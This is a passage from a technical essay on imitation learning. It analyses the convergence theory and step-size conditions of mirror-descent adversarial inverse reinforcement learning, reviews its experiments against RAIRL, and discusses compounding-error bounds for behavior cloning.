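The step size changes the variance term by a factor of about two hundred but leaves the bias term unchanged, so bias rises from 4% of the error in the top row to about 90% in the bottom row. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) contains a bound of the same form for constant-step mirror descent with biased gradients. The step size multiplies the noise term, so smaller steps shrink it, but the leading bias term does not depend on the step size.

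The bias is the same for every step size only on the log-odds scale, where the update does its averaging. At step size 1 the learner copies each estimate in turn, so its probability of a left turn averages 0.80 over time, although it never holds a policy of 0.80. This average rises toward 0.821 as the step shrinks, so anyone who evaluates a fluctuating learner by averaging its probabilities would get a result that depends on the step size.

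### The theorems of Lei and Zhou

Lei and Zhou prove results for mirror descent that cover the junction as a special case. Their learner receives independent examples and takes one mirror-descent step on each example's loss. The target w* minimizes the expected loss, and the error is the expected Bregman divergence from w* to the learner's current value w_t. They assume convex, smooth losses and some conditions on the mirror map.

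If the noise persists, so that no single value of w brings the gradient to zero on every example, the expected error tends to zero if and only if

η_t → 0 and Σ η_t = ∞.

For smooth mirror maps, the error then cannot fall faster than a constant times 1/T. Step sizes proportional to 1/(t + 1) achieve that rate if the expected loss curves strongly enough around its minimum.

If there is no noise at w*, the step sizes only need to sum to infinity, provided that each stays below a fixed limit. A constant step size then converges geometrically, meaning that the error shrinks by at least a fixed factor at each step.

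Both results concern an average over many possible runs. For a guarantee about a single run, Lei and Zhou prove that w_t converges to w* *almost surely*, meaning with probability one, if

Σ η_t = ∞ and Σ η_t² < ∞.

In the junction example, if η_t = 1/t² from the second step on, the step sizes have a finite sum, and exactly half of the learner's initial distance from z* remains however many estimates arrive. With a constant step size, the sum diverges but the fluctuations persist. Step sizes of 1/√t satisfy the condition for convergence in expectation, but their squares sum to infinity, so the almost-sure theorem does not cover them. The learner may still converge in every run, because the theorem gives only a sufficient condition.

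The decaying step sizes that noise requires slow the learner unnecessarily when there is no noise. Suppose the estimate stays at 0.7 and the learner starts elsewhere. After a hundred steps, step sizes of 1/(t + 1) leave about 1% of the initial error in log-odds, whereas a constant step size of 0.1 leaves about 0.003%. Constant steps also work in ordinary reinforcement learning, where the learner has a known reward and exact values for its actions. In *On the Policy Convergence of Policy Mirror Descent Methods*, Li and Wei (2026) prove that, for a broad class of mirror maps, the policy converges to an optimal one under any constant step size, even when several policies are optimal. It reaches the limit in finitely many steps with the squared distance, but only approaches it with negative entropy.

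### One step at a time

All of Lei and Zhou's theorems rest on an identity for the progress made in one step. For the imitation cost at a single state, it reads

E[D_Ω(π*‖π_{t+1})] = D_Ω(π*‖π_t) − η_t [D_Ω(π*‖π_t) + D_Ω(π_t‖π*)] + E[D_Ω(π_t‖π_{t+1})].

The expectation is over the estimate at step t. The middle term represents the pull toward π* and is proportional to the step size and the remaining distance. The last term measures how far the step moves the learner, including any movement due to noise, and is proportional to η_t² for small steps.

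Write A_t for the expected divergence D_Ω(π*‖π_t). Once the steps are small enough, the smoothness of Ω turns the identity into

A_{t+1} ≤ (1 − η_t/2) A_t + b η_t²,

where b is proportional to the variance of the estimates in the dual coordinates. Halving the step halves the pull but quarters the noise, which is why shrinking steps can eventually win.

The noise-free theorem follows by setting b to zero, since a constant step then multiplies A_t by at most 1 − η/2 each time. With noise, choose η_t = 4/(t + 1) and multiply the inequality by t(t + 1):

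t(t + 1) A_{t+1} ≤ (t − 1)t A_t + 16b.

So (t − 1)t A_t grows by at most 16b per step. After T steps it is at most about 16bT, so A_T is at most about 16b/T.

If the squared step sizes have a finite sum, the total noise still to come in a single run is finite and shrinks to zero. The divergence plus this remaining noise is nonnegative and never rises on average, so by a theorem of Doob it converges with probability one. Its limit must be zero because the expected divergence tends to zero.

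### Carrying the theorems over to imitation

Han and colleagues adapt these proofs closely, using the divergence between the learner and the current estimate as the loss. The table lists their results. A positive minimum loss again means the estimates keep fluctuating.

| Result | Lowest expected cost | Step sizes | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem 1 | Positive | η_t → 0 and Σ η_t = ∞ | These conditions are necessary and sufficient for the expected divergence from π* to the learner to tend to zero |
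| Theorem 1, part (a) | Positive | η_t → 0 | The learner's expected cost is at least c/(T − n), for constants c and n |
| Theorem 1, part (b) | Positive | η_t = 4/(t + 1) | The expected divergence from π* falls as 1/T |
| Theorem 2 | Zero | Σ η_t = ∞ | This condition is necessary and sufficient for the expected cost to vanish; a constant step brings the learner to π_E geometrically |
| Proposition 1 | Positive, with the expert outside Π | Σ η_t = ∞ and Σ η_t² < ∞ | The learner converges to π* almost surely |

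The first step of the schedule in part (b) has size 2, so the learner's log-odds overshoot the first estimate by as much as they initially fell short of it. The third step has size 1, which sets the log-odds to the third estimate and discards everything before it. From then on, the weight on each estimate grows roughly with the cube of its position in the sequence. The learner's variance ends up about 2.3 times that of a plain running average, but the influence of poor early estimates fades much faster.

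Theorem 1 concerns convergence to π*, but the proof that its step-size conditions are necessary starts from a learner that converges to the expert's policy, π_E, and reverses the order of the divergence's arguments. To show that the sum of the step sizes must diverge, the proof also assumes an "ideal case" in which the estimates converge exactly to π_E. If they did, and π_E were in the policy class as the proof assumes, the lowest expected cost would be zero, which contradicts the theorem's premise.

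The claim itself survives for independent estimates with a constant mean, and the log-odds give a short proof. Let V_t be the learner's mean squared distance from z*. Then

V_{t+1} = (1 − η_t)² V_t + η_t² σ².

If V_t tends to zero, then η_t²σ² must too, so the steps have to shrink to zero. Once the steps are below 1, V_t can tend to zero only if the product of the factors (1 − η_t)² does, which requires the steps to have an infinite sum. The same argument works for other choices of Ω in their own dual coordinates, under the smoothness that Han and colleagues assume and as long as the policy class does not constrain the updates.

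Part (a) is also weaker than its counterpart in Lei and Zhou, who bound the learner's distance from its target. Han and colleagues instead bound the cost, which they already assume cannot fall below some positive number. A lower bound that shrinks to zero as 1/T adds nothing to that assumption once T is large, and it doesn't limit how fast the learner can approach π*. The Cauchy–Schwarz argument at the junction does give such a limit, of order 1/T.

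The proof of part (b) has a gap that matters more in practice. On the way to the inequality for A_t, Han and colleagues drop the term

η_t ⟨∇Ω(π*) − ∇Ω(π̄_t), π* − π_t⟩.

The noise in the estimates averages zero if their dual mean is π* at every step, whatever came before. But the definition of π* only requires the dual mean to approach π* in the limit. Suppose the mean log-odds of the estimates exceed z* by t^(−1/4) at step t. A running average still converges to z*, but after ten thousand steps it is off by about 0.13, roughly twenty times the standard deviation due to noise. Its squared error after T steps falls as 1/√T instead of 1/T.

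Other work on mirror descent explicitly accounts for such errors. *On-line Pick-Freeze Mirror algorithm for Sensitity Analysis* (2025) proves almost-sure convergence for an entropy-based algorithm whose gradients are biased because it estimates an unknown mean as it runs. *Stochastic Mirror Descent under Dependent Observations* (2026) finds that its error bound still holds if the gradients' bias is small enough. Han and colleagues' theorems would need a similar condition on how quickly the estimates approach their long-run mean.

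The assumption that the learner's trajectories cover every state matters too. Suppose the learner uses step sizes of 1/t but reaches one junction only at t = 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. Its step sizes there are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which sum to 1. About 29% of its initial error at that junction therefore never goes away, even though the sum of step sizes over all t diverges. Basing the step size at each junction on a separate count of visits would fix this example, as long as the visits never stop. The learner's own policy determines which junctions it reaches, so training itself can make visits to a junction this rare.

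### Does the regret fall as 1/T?

Han and colleagues also state a bound on *regret*. They define it as the learner's average cost over the first T steps, minus the lowest average cost that any fixed policy would have had against the same estimates. They conclude that regret falls as 1/T whether the estimates settle or keep fluctuating.

When the estimates converge, the conclusion holds with a constant step size. The learner's excess cost then shrinks geometrically, so its total over training stays bounded and its average falls as 1/T.

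The bound for fluctuating estimates relies on Proposition 1, which guarantees eventual convergence but gives no rate. Its conditions allow very slow schedules. For example, steps of 1/(t ln t) satisfy both conditions, but a learner that uses them from the third step on still has about 6% of its initial error in log-odds after a million steps. Steps of t^(−0.6) also satisfy the conditions, and the average excess cost then falls only as T^(−0.6).

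Even with the best schedules, the average excess loss shrinks as (ln T)/T rather than 1/T. Under squared distance, a learner that averages all its past estimates has an expected excess loss of σ²/(t − 1) at step t, where σ² is now the variance of the estimates themselves. The total over T steps is roughly σ² ln T, so the average is about σ² (ln T)/T, which for ten thousand steps is about nine times σ²/T. No schedule can remove the logarithm, because none can bring the excess loss at each step below order 1/t. Comparing the learner with the best policy in hindsight instead of π* only raises the regret, because that policy does at least as well as π* on the estimates that arrived.

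An extra factor of ln T matters little in most applications. The slow schedules are a bigger concern for anyone who chooses step sizes by Proposition 1 alone. In either case, regret compares the learner with a policy that fits the estimates, so a learner can have almost no regret and still be far from the expert.

### Estimates that overlap

Independent estimates are convenient for proofs, but successive estimates often share data or come from a neural network that changes only a little between steps. Khodadadian (2026), in *Stochastic Tracking of Drifting Affine Fixed Points*, analyzes a constant-step update that includes the junction's update as a special case, and allows for correlated noise. Suppose the correlation between two estimates is χ for neighbors, χ² for those two steps apart, and so on. The learner's long-run variance is then

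σ² × η/(2 − η) × (1 + rχ)/(1 − rχ), where r = 1 − η.

With η = 0.1 and independent estimates, the learner keeps about 5% of the variance. If neighboring estimates have a correlation of 0.9, it keeps about 50%. Smaller steps still help, but the learner needs many more of them, because a run of similar estimates carries little more information than one.

As the correlation approaches 1, the product of the last two factors approaches 1, and the learner keeps all the variance at any fixed step size. In this limit, every step reuses the same small log, so the error in that log counts as bias.

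### Estimates that respond to the learner

In Han and colleagues' adversarial algorithm, the estimate can depend on the learner's current policy if the discriminator does not finish training at each step.

A simple version of this dependence fits Khodadadian's model. Suppose the estimate's log-odds have mean κθ + (1 − κ)z_t, where θ is some target and z_t is the learner's own position. The fixed point is still θ, but the pull toward it is only κ times as strong. With a constant step, the learner's long-run variance becomes ησ²/(κ(2 − ηκ)). With η = 0.1 and κ = 0.2, it keeps about a quarter of the estimates' variance, compared with a twentieth at κ = 1. Steps of 1/t also do badly here, leaving about 14% of the initial error after ten thousand steps.

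Other forms of dependence can move the fixed point or remove it. For instance, if the estimate's log-odds are always one unit above the learner's, the learner keeps moving toward certainty and never settles.

Paul and Bhatnagar (2026), in *Stochastic Mirror Descent under Iterate-Dependent Markov Noise*, prove a convergence theorem for cases where the learner's position affects the data it receives. They require the data to have a single long-run distribution for each fixed position, and the average update to follow a gradient, or a generalized gradient, of one fixed objective. Under these and some technical conditions, if the step sizes sum to infinity but their squares have a finite sum, the learner converges almost surely to the objective's stationary points, where no small allowed change lowers the objective to first order. For smooth convex objectives, the number of samples needed for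 a given accuracy matches the classical rate for independent noise.

Their theorem could cover adversarial imitation, but someone would have to show that a discriminator meets these requirements during training. Han and colleagues' proofs do not address the dependence.

### Estimates that drift

A fixed point can also move during training, because the driver's habits change or the estimator is still improving. Suppose the driver's chance of a left turn rises from 80% to 92% over a thousand steps, a steady increase of 0.001 per step in log-odds. The estimates of the log-odds are correct on average at every step, with the same variance of 0.456 as before. A learner with steps of 1/t lags behind this change because its steps shrink, as stationary noise requires, and so give equal weight to old and new estimates. It ends at about 87% and would fall further behind if the drift continued.

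Khodadadian bounds the total squared error of a constant-step learner by a sum of three terms. For the junction's update with independent noise over T steps, they are

d²/η + ησ²T/(2 − η) + W/η²,

where d is the initial error and W is the sum of the squared movements of the target. Larger steps reduce the contributions of the starting point and the drift, but they let in more noise. For small steps and a learner that starts on target, a good compromise is η = (2W/(σ²T))^(1/3), which is about 0.016 for this driver. The learner then ends at about 91%, with a standard deviation of about half a percentage point.

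*Tracking Drift* (2026) derives a related inequality for mirror descent with a moving target, in which the term for each movement of the target is also divided by the step size. The inequality assumes that the step size never decreases, whereas Lei and Zhou require it to decrease when the target is stationary and the noise persists.

Small steps also help when the learner cannot carry out each update exactly. In the method of Han and colleagues, each reward update changes the policy that reinforcement learning has to find. *An analysis of Mirror-Descent Soft Actor-Critic* (2026) studies this problem in an algorithm that trains a policy alongside estimates of how good its actions are. Smaller mirror-descent steps make the changing target easier for the policy to follow. But the bound on the final error contains a term proportional to 1/(λn), for step size λ and n updates, so steps that are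 too small leave the learner short of its goal.

Choosing the compromise step size for a drifting driver requires knowing the noise level and the amount of drift. Khodadadian instead runs several learners with different constant steps and gives more weight to those whose predictions have been closest to additional, unbiased observations of the target. An imitation learner would need observations of π* for this. If π* differs from the expert's policy, a better step size would only make the learner follow π* more closely. Some error also remains under any method. Khodadadian proves that in a one-dimensional model with Gaussian noise, over a range of drift that includes this example, no estimator can improve on the tuned constant step by more than a constant factor in the worst case, even if it sees all the observations before making its first estimate.

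## Do experiments bear out the mirror-descent account?

The experiments support part of the mirror-descent account. In tests by Han and colleagues, learners that took small mirror-descent steps usually ended closer to the expert than learners that copied each new estimate, and they varied less from run to run. The theory predicts both effects when estimates scatter around the expert. The tests do not check the theory's more distinctive claim, that a learner settles at the dual mean of its estimates even when that is not the expert's policy, because none of them measures where the dual mean lies.

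### The algorithm and its rival

Han and colleagues call their algorithm mirror descent adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, or MD-AIRL. It trains four neural networks: the learner's policy, an explicit estimate of the expert's policy, a reward function, and a network that compares how often the expert and the learner visit each state.

In each round, two discriminators learn to tell demonstrations from the learner's own trajectories. One receives only the state. The other also receives the action, and its score depends on the ratio of the estimated expert's probability of that action to the learner's. Training this discriminator therefore trains the expert estimate. At the junction, which has only one state, the discriminator gives a left turn the score π̄(left)/(π̄(left) + π(left)), and the best-fitting estimate is the share of left turns in the demonstrations.

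The reward network defines its own policy, π_φ. Training fits π_φ to the theory's weighted compromise between the expert estimate and the learner's current policy, averaging over states from both the demonstrations and the learner. Reinforcement learning then moves the learner toward π_φ. The inverse step size, 1/η_t, increases linearly over the rounds from a chosen start value to a chosen end value.

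To form the full reward, Han and colleagues multiply the mirror-descent reward by a coefficient λ and add the state discriminator's signal, which draws the learner toward states the expert visits. The theorems do not cover this added signal, and Han and colleagues list the "impurity" among the method's limitations.

The comparison method is regularized adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (RAIRL). Jeon, Su and colleagues (2020) designed it in *Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* to work with many choices of Ω. RAIRL learns the reward directly through its discriminator and has no separate expert estimate or step-size schedule.

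Jeon and colleagues describe each RAIRL update as a balance between approaching the expert and staying near the previous policy. At the junction, with negative entropy as Ω, the pull toward the previous policy cancels out. An ideal discriminator produces the reward ln π_t + ln(π̄_t/π_t), which equals ln π̄_t, and the policy that maximizes this reward with an entropy bonus is π̄_t. A learner at 50% with an estimate of 70% would therefore move straight to 70%, as it would under mirror descent with a step size of 1. In practice, reinforcement learning rarely optimizes the policy fully in each round, so RAIRL moves only part of the way, but nothing in its design makes those moves shrink over time.

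### Following a noisy estimate in two dimensions

The cleanest test uses no discriminator. The expert's policy is a two-dimensional Gaussian centered at (5, 3), and the learner starts as one centered at (0, 0). A separate model estimates the expert's policy by maximum likelihood, with a learning rate high enough to keep the estimate fluctuating, and the learner takes 100 mirror-descent steps toward that estimate. The table gives the learner's final divergence from the expert, averaged over ten trials. The Tsallis regularizer, with parameter q, gives negative entropy at q = 1 and the squared distance at q = 2.

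| Step size, first to last | Negative entropy | Tsallis, q = 1.1 | Tsallis, q = 1.5 | Tsallis, q = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 0.086 | 0.154 | 0.222 | 0.112 |
| 0.5 to 0.5 | 0.067 | 0.076 | 0.038 | 0.061 |
| 0.2 to 0.2 | 0.011 | 0.032 | 1.212 | 0.018 |
| 1 to 0.1 | 0.007 | 0.009 | 0.017 | 0.021 |
| 1 to 0.01 | 0.015 | 0.011 | 0.021 | 0.033 |

A learner with a constant step size of 1 copies the estimate, so the top row shows how far the estimate was from the expert. When the step size fell from 1 to 0.1, the learner ended 5 to 17 times closer to the expert.

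Under the variance formula for constant steps, a step size of 0.2 would leave about 11% of the estimate's divergence, and 0.5 would leave about 33%, if the estimates were independent and centered on the expert. The measured shares under negative entropy are 12%, which agrees well, and 78%, which does not. However, the standard deviations are nearly as large as the averages, and successive estimates from one model are unlikely to be independent.

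Under all four regularizers, the schedule in the bottom row, from 1 to 0.01, did worse than the one that stopped at 0.1. This fits the theory too, though less obviously. Over 100 steps, a schedule from 1 to 0.01 is exactly η_t = 1/t, so the learner is a running average of every estimate so far. The estimating model began at the learner's own starting policy, far from the expert, and those early errors stay in the average.

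One entry breaks the pattern. With q = 1.5 and a constant step of 0.2, the learner ended consistently far from the expert, at 1.212 with a standard deviation of only 0.0001 across the ten trials. Han and colleagues do not explain this result.

This test shows that averaging removes scatter, but it can't show whether the learner was approaching the dual mean or the expert. A maximum-likelihood model fitted to clean samples fluctuates around the expert, so the dual mean and the expert almost coincide.

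### Bandits with up to 10,000 actions

A bandit is a problem with a single state, like the junction, but usually with many more actions. Han and colleagues gave an expert random preferences over 100, 1,000 or 10,000 actions and trained both methods on batches of 16 expert actions. Their settings list 300,000 training steps with 50 steps per update, or 6,000 updates, so the experiment is closer to the driver observed in fresh batches of five turns than to a driver with one short log.

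Each score is the final divergence multiplied by the number of actions, measured over five runs. With the Tsallis regularizer and 1,000 actions, MD-AIRL scored 0.24 ± 0.03 and RAIRL 0.55 ± 0.13. Because this divergence is the squared distance, the typical error per action is about 0.5 times the average action's probability for MD-AIRL and 0.7 times for RAIRL.

MD-AIRL had the lower average in all 14 comparisons that produced a number, but the quoted ranges are clearly separate in only two. With negative entropy and 1,000 actions, for example, MD-AIRL scored 125 ± 61 and the other method scored 140 ± 88. The spread is more consistent evidence, since it was smaller for MD-AIRL in all 14.

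With 10,000 actions and the Tsallis regularizer, RAIRL scored 4.95 ± 2.3 and MD-AIRL scored 4.21 ± 0.2. MD-AIRL's spread was more than 90% smaller, but its average was only 15% lower. Its learners ended at nearly the same distance from the expert every time, with a typical error of twice the average action's probability. Either a fixed point away from the expert or stopping training too early would produce this pattern, and telling them apart would require measuring the fixed point.

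The step sizes also make the results harder to interpret. They started at 2 and ended at 0.5, and for the first third of the run they were above 1, where each update overshoots the estimate. Han and colleagues attribute MD-AIRL's poor early scores to this. With a constant step size of 0.5, a learner keeps a third of the variance of independent estimates, as if it had averaged only three of them. The schedule would meet the theorems' conditions if it continued indefinitely, but it would need about 400,000 updates to reach a step size of 0.01, and the runs covered only the first 6,000.

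### Simulated locomotion

The larger tests use MuJoCo, a physics simulator in which a policy controls the joints of a simulated body. Han and colleagues trained learners on four bodies (Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah and Ant) with either 4 or 100 expert demonstrations and several values of q. MD-AIRL had a higher average return than RAIRL in 30 of the 32 settings, with five runs each. If the settings were independent, chance alone would almost never produce this result. They share bodies and design choices, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than that, but a consistent advantage is still the most plausible explanation.

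However, return is a poor measure of where a policy settles. Jeon and colleagues found that RAIRL matched the expert's return on Hopper, Walker and HalfCheetah for every value of q they tried, but the learned policies' divergences from the expert's policy differed widely. Han and colleagues ran a smaller but more direct test, in which a point on a plane had to reach four goals equally often, as in the demonstrations. MD-AIRL spread its visits more evenly than RAIRL.

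It is also unclear how much of the locomotion advantage comes from mirror descent. The coefficient λ was 0.01 for three bodies and 0.001 for Ant, so the mirror-descent term had at most a hundredth of the weight of the state-matching term. MD-AIRL differs from RAIRL in both its discriminators and its step-size schedule, and Han and colleagues report no locomotion runs that keep the MD-AIRL design but hold the step size at 1.

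The choice of baseline may matter on Ant. Han and colleagues compared MD-AIRL with a version of RAIRL that builds its reward from a policy network, because the two have similar expressive power. In Jeon and colleagues' own tests on Ant, a version of RAIRL with an ordinary reward network did much better than the policy-network version, though neither reached the expert's return within two million steps.

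Anyone repeating the experiments with the code that Han, Kim and colleagues (2022) released for *Mirror Descent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* will also have to supply their own expert trajectories. They will have to choose a final step size for Hopper too, because the code's example command ends at 0.05 and the paper's settings give 0.1.

### Noisy demonstrations

To simulate an imperfect expert, Han and colleagues added Gaussian noise at a scale of 0.01 or 0.5 to 100 demonstrations. These are the returns with negative entropy:

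| Body | RAIRL, noise 0.01 | MD-AIRL, noise 0.01 | RAIRL, noise 0.5 | MD-AIRL, noise 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,636 ± 391 | 3,669 ± 178 | 3,574 ± 508 | 3,653 ± 268 |
| Walker2d | 2,857 ± 940 | 3,386 ± 954 | 2,451 ± 1,393 | 3,253 ± 1,396 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,354 ± 64 | 4,373 ± 68 | 4,217 ± 661 | 4,337 ± 106 |
| Ant | 4,494 ± 383 | 4,658 ± 201 | 3,778 ± 506 | 4,284 ± 330 |

MD-AIRL has the higher average in every pair, and also in the eight pairs with the Tsallis regularizer. The largest gap in the table, about 800 on Walker2d at the higher noise level, is among the least certain, with a standard error of about 880 if each average comes from five runs, as in the other locomotion tests.

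Much of MD-AIRL's advantage was already present when the noise was negligible. On Walker2d with the Tsallis regularizer, raising the noise from 0.01 to 0.5 reduced MD-AIRL's return by 15% and RAIRL's by 11%. With negative entropy, the reductions were 4% and 14%. MD-AIRL may simply be a steadier algorithm on Walker2d, with or without noise.

Han and colleagues also measured the divergence between the learner and the clean expert, which was generally lower for MD-AIRL than for RAIRL. They take this as support for their theory. But the theory predicts that the learner approaches the dual mean of estimates fitted to noisy data, which need not be the clean expert. The lower divergence is compatible with that prediction but does not test it.

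### Later comparisons and uses

All these results date from 2022, and later benchmarks do not always include MD-AIRL. *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025), for example, tests its method on Hopper, Walker2d and the harder Humanoid against behavior cloning, Ho and Ermon's original adversarial method, and the newer OPT-AIL, but not against MD-AIRL. The 2022 scores therefore cannot show how MD-AIRL would rank among current methods.

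In *Variational Online Mirror Descent for Robust Learning in Schrödinger Bridge*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2025) also tested the same update on Schrödinger bridges, which model the most likely random process that carries one probability distribution into another. In place of an expert, an existing solver supplies a changing estimate of the best bridge, and the learner takes mirror-descent steps toward it. They explicitly assume that the estimates have a long-run dual mean. They also prove a weaker regret bound, in which average regret falls as 1/√T instead of 1/T.

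In a small synthetic test, constant step sizes below 1 did better than the solver, a step size of 1 roughly matched it, and step sizes above 1 did worse, as the theory predicts. A step size that decreased from 1 to 0.05 did best.

The main benchmark consists of 12 problems with known solutions, each tried with two solvers. Han and colleagues count an improvement in 23 of the 24 cases, although one of these is a tie at the printed precision. For one solver, they also tried ordinary averaging by keeping a moving average of its parameters. This control was missing in 2022, and it matters because any averaging should reduce scatter. Mirror descent had a lower error than the moving average in all 12 problems, but the margin, which reflects what the geometry adds beyond averaging, varied greatly. In one 16-dimensional problem, the error was 0.040% with the moving average and 0.012% with mirror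 descent. In one with 128 dimensions, the error fell from 0.092% to 0.042% with the moving average and to 0.040% with mirror descent. These tests, too, measure distance to the correct answer and not to the dual mean.

### A direct test

To test the account directly, an experimenter would need to know the expert's policy, control the bias in the estimates, and calculate the resting point in advance. The junction is enough for a first version. The driver's probability would be 0.8, and the learner would receive estimates of 0.7 and 0.9 at random. The account predicts that the learner settles at 0.821 under the KL divergence and 0.800 under the squared distance. With steps of 1/t, about 600 estimates would separate these values by five standard deviations. Adding 0.5 to the log-odds of every estimate should then move the KL learner's resting point to about 0.883, while a learner that recovered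 the expert's policy would stay at 0.8.

The same test is possible with the Gaussian policies used in locomotion, where the predicted differences can be much larger. Suppose half the estimates of a joint's action have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the other half have mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5. Under the KL divergence, the dual mean weights each estimate by its precision, the inverse of its variance. The precisions are 1 and 4, so the learner should settle at a mean action of 0.8 instead of the midpoint, 0.5. Turning off the state-matching reward would ensure that nothing else moved the learner.

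These versions test the update with estimates that the experimenter sets. To test the full adversarial algorithm, one could save MD-AIRL's expert estimate at regular intervals, compute the dual mean of the later estimates at a fixed set of states, and compare it with both the learner's final policy and the expert's. If the learner ended near the expert but far from the dual mean, its closeness to the expert would be due to the discriminators or the state-matching reward rather than, as in the theory, to mirror descent.

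## How far from the expert can too few demonstrations leave the learner?

Many imitation learners train on one fixed log of demonstrations, rather than a stream of changing estimates, until the training loss stops falling. The policy such a learner settles on depends on the log and, in states the log doesn't cover, on the learner's default behavior. Even with clean data, this policy can differ from the expert's because the recorded frequencies don't match the expert's true probabilities, as in the ten-turn log that gave 0.7 instead of 0.8, or because the log misses a state altogether. On long journeys, missing states can do far more damage than inaccurate frequencies.

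### States missing from the log

The behavior-cloning penalty does not include the policy's probabilities at states missing from the log, so its gradient with respect to them is zero. A learner that stores a separate probability for each junction and starts at an even chance will therefore stay at an even chance at every unrecorded junction, however long it trains. A neural network shares parameters between states, so training also changes its behavior at unrecorded junctions. But that change depends on the network's design and starting weights, and the log has no direct evidence of what the expert does at those junctions.

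Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020) make the same point in terms of likelihood in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*. If the expert is deterministic, all deterministic policies that copy the recorded action in every recorded state make the demonstrations equally probable, whatever they do elsewhere. Maximum likelihood therefore cannot distinguish between them, and the learner needs another rule for unrecorded states. One of the paper's algorithms picks uniformly among the actions there. A mirror-descent learner has the same problem, because its estimate of the expert at an unrecorded state is the estimator's default, and its fixed point there is that default too.

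The *missing mass* is the probability that the expert's next state isn't in the log. A state with probability p is absent from all N independent observations with probability (1 − p)^N, so the expected missing mass is the sum of p(1 − p)^N over all states.

Suppose the driver reaches one of 21 junctions at each step of a trip. The central junction has probability 80%, and each of the 20 side junctions has probability 1%. The driver always makes the same turn at a given junction and step, but may turn differently at that junction on another step. The learner therefore needs a separate record for each step, and N trips give it N observations per step.

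| Recorded trips | Chance that the log misses a given side junction at a given step | Expected missing mass |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 18% |
| 100 | 37% | 7.3% |
| 300 | 4.9% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 0.0009% |

After 100 demonstrated trips, about 7% of the driver's arrivals are at junctions the learner has never seen at that step. If the learner guesses between left and right there, it makes a wrong turn on about 3.7% of all arrivals.

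No single state can contribute much to the missing mass, because a common state is almost certain to be in the log and a very rare one seldom comes up. The contribution is largest when the state's probability is 1/(N + 1), and Rajaraman and colleagues show that it is then at most 4/(9N). With S states, the expected missing mass at each step is therefore at most 4S/(9N).

### How small errors compound

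The cost of a 3.7% error rate depends on what happens after a wrong turn. If the learner can get straight back on its route, its losses grow in proportion to the length of the trip. Suppose instead that each correct turn earns a reward of 1, and that a wrong turn leads to a closed yard where the learner earns nothing for the rest of the trip. With 100 recorded trips, the expected returns are:

| Steps in the trip | Driver's return | Learner's return | Loss |
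|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 8.2 | 1.8 |
| 20 | 20 | 13.8 | 6.2 |

Each time the trip doubles in length, the loss more than triples, an effect called *compounding error*. This happens because a longer trip has more chances for a wrong turn and each wrong turn loses more reward.

### The worst case without a map

The town above closely follows a construction by Rajaraman and colleagues. They consider learners that do not know the environment's *transitions*, meaning where each action leads. They prove that for every such learner, there is some environment and deterministic expert for which the expected loss of return is at least a constant times SH²/N, where H is the horizon, up to a ceiling proportional to H.

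Their environment has S − 2 rare states, each with probability 1/(N + 1), one common state and one bad state. The expert's action earns a reward of 1 and draws the next state afresh. Any other action sends the learner to the bad state for the rest of the episode, with no reward. They pick the expert's action at random for each state and step, so the log doesn't show which action is correct in an unrecorded state. With A actions, any learner picks the correct action there with probability 1/A.

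At each step, the learner meets an unrecorded state with probability of order S/N. The chance that it has made a mistake by step t is therefore of order St/N, and after a mistake it loses one unit of reward per step. Adding St/N over all H steps gives an expected total loss of order SH²/N.

When the expert is deterministic, behavior cloning achieves this rate, so no algorithm can improve on its worst case by more than a constant factor. Earlier theory had shown a quadratic performance gap only for a particular learner, in an example that behavior cloning solves perfectly after a single demonstration.

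Each rare state in the proof has probability 1/(N + 1), so these states become rarer as N grows. The bound therefore describes the worst town for each log size. In any single town with finitely many junctions, the missing mass eventually falls exponentially with N, as the first table shows.

Querying the expert does not improve the worst-case rate. In interactive methods such as DAgger, the learner chooses its own actions and asks what the expert would do in the states it reaches. But in this environment, a learner that ignores the expert's answer goes to the bad state, where it can learn nothing more that is useful. It learns most by following the expert's answer every time, and N episodes of doing so produce the same data as N demonstrations.

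Queries to the expert can still help when mistakes are recoverable. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* measures recoverability by the most reward that one wrong action can lose if the expert takes over afterward. When that amount is small and the policy has separate parameters for each step, DAgger has a better guarantee than cloning.

### What a map adds

In the town with the closed yard, a learner that knew the transitions could choose the correct turn even at an unrecorded junction. The driver never enters the yard, so the correct turn is the one that doesn't lead there.

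Mimic-MD, an algorithm also due to Rajaraman and colleagues, generalizes this reasoning. It splits the demonstrations in half and copies the expert in every state that appears in the first half. It uses the second half to estimate how often the expert takes each action in each state after passing through a state missing from the first half. It then chooses actions in the remaining states so that its own visit frequencies, computed from the known transitions, match those estimates as closely as possible. Its expected loss is at most of order SH^(3/2)/N. For a horizon of 100, this bound is 10 times smaller than SH²/N, ignoring constants.

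Rajaraman, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally*, prove that the exponent 3/2 is the best possible with three or more states. They attribute the improvement to planning. A learner that knows the transitions can steer back to where the expert would have been after a mistake. Otherwise, a mistake at any step can ruin the rest of the episode, so the chances of a mistake add up over the steps.

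With the same number of demonstrations, Mimic-MD does better than behavior cloning because it has a better way of choosing among the policies that fit the recorded states equally well.

### When the horizon drops out of the bound

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* reaches what looks like the opposite conclusion. If the expert is deterministic and belongs to a finite policy class Π, cloning with the logarithmic penalty loses at most

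8R ln(2|Π|/δ)/N

with probability at least 1 − δ. Here R is the largest possible total reward in an episode and |Π| is the number of policies in the class. The horizon does not appear.

The proof compares whole trajectories. The learner and the expert behave identically until they first disagree, so the chance of at least one disagreement is the same whichever of them chooses the actions. Moving from the expert's states to the learner's therefore adds no factor of H. A disagreement lowers total reward by at most R, and maximum likelihood over trajectories keeps the chance of a disagreement to order ln|Π|/N.

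The two results are compatible because both R and ln|Π| can grow with the horizon. If every step can earn a reward of 1, then R = H. If the policy can differ at every step, there are A^(SH) deterministic policies over S states and A actions, so ln|Π| = HS ln A. The table shows the resulting bounds without constants or the dependence on δ.

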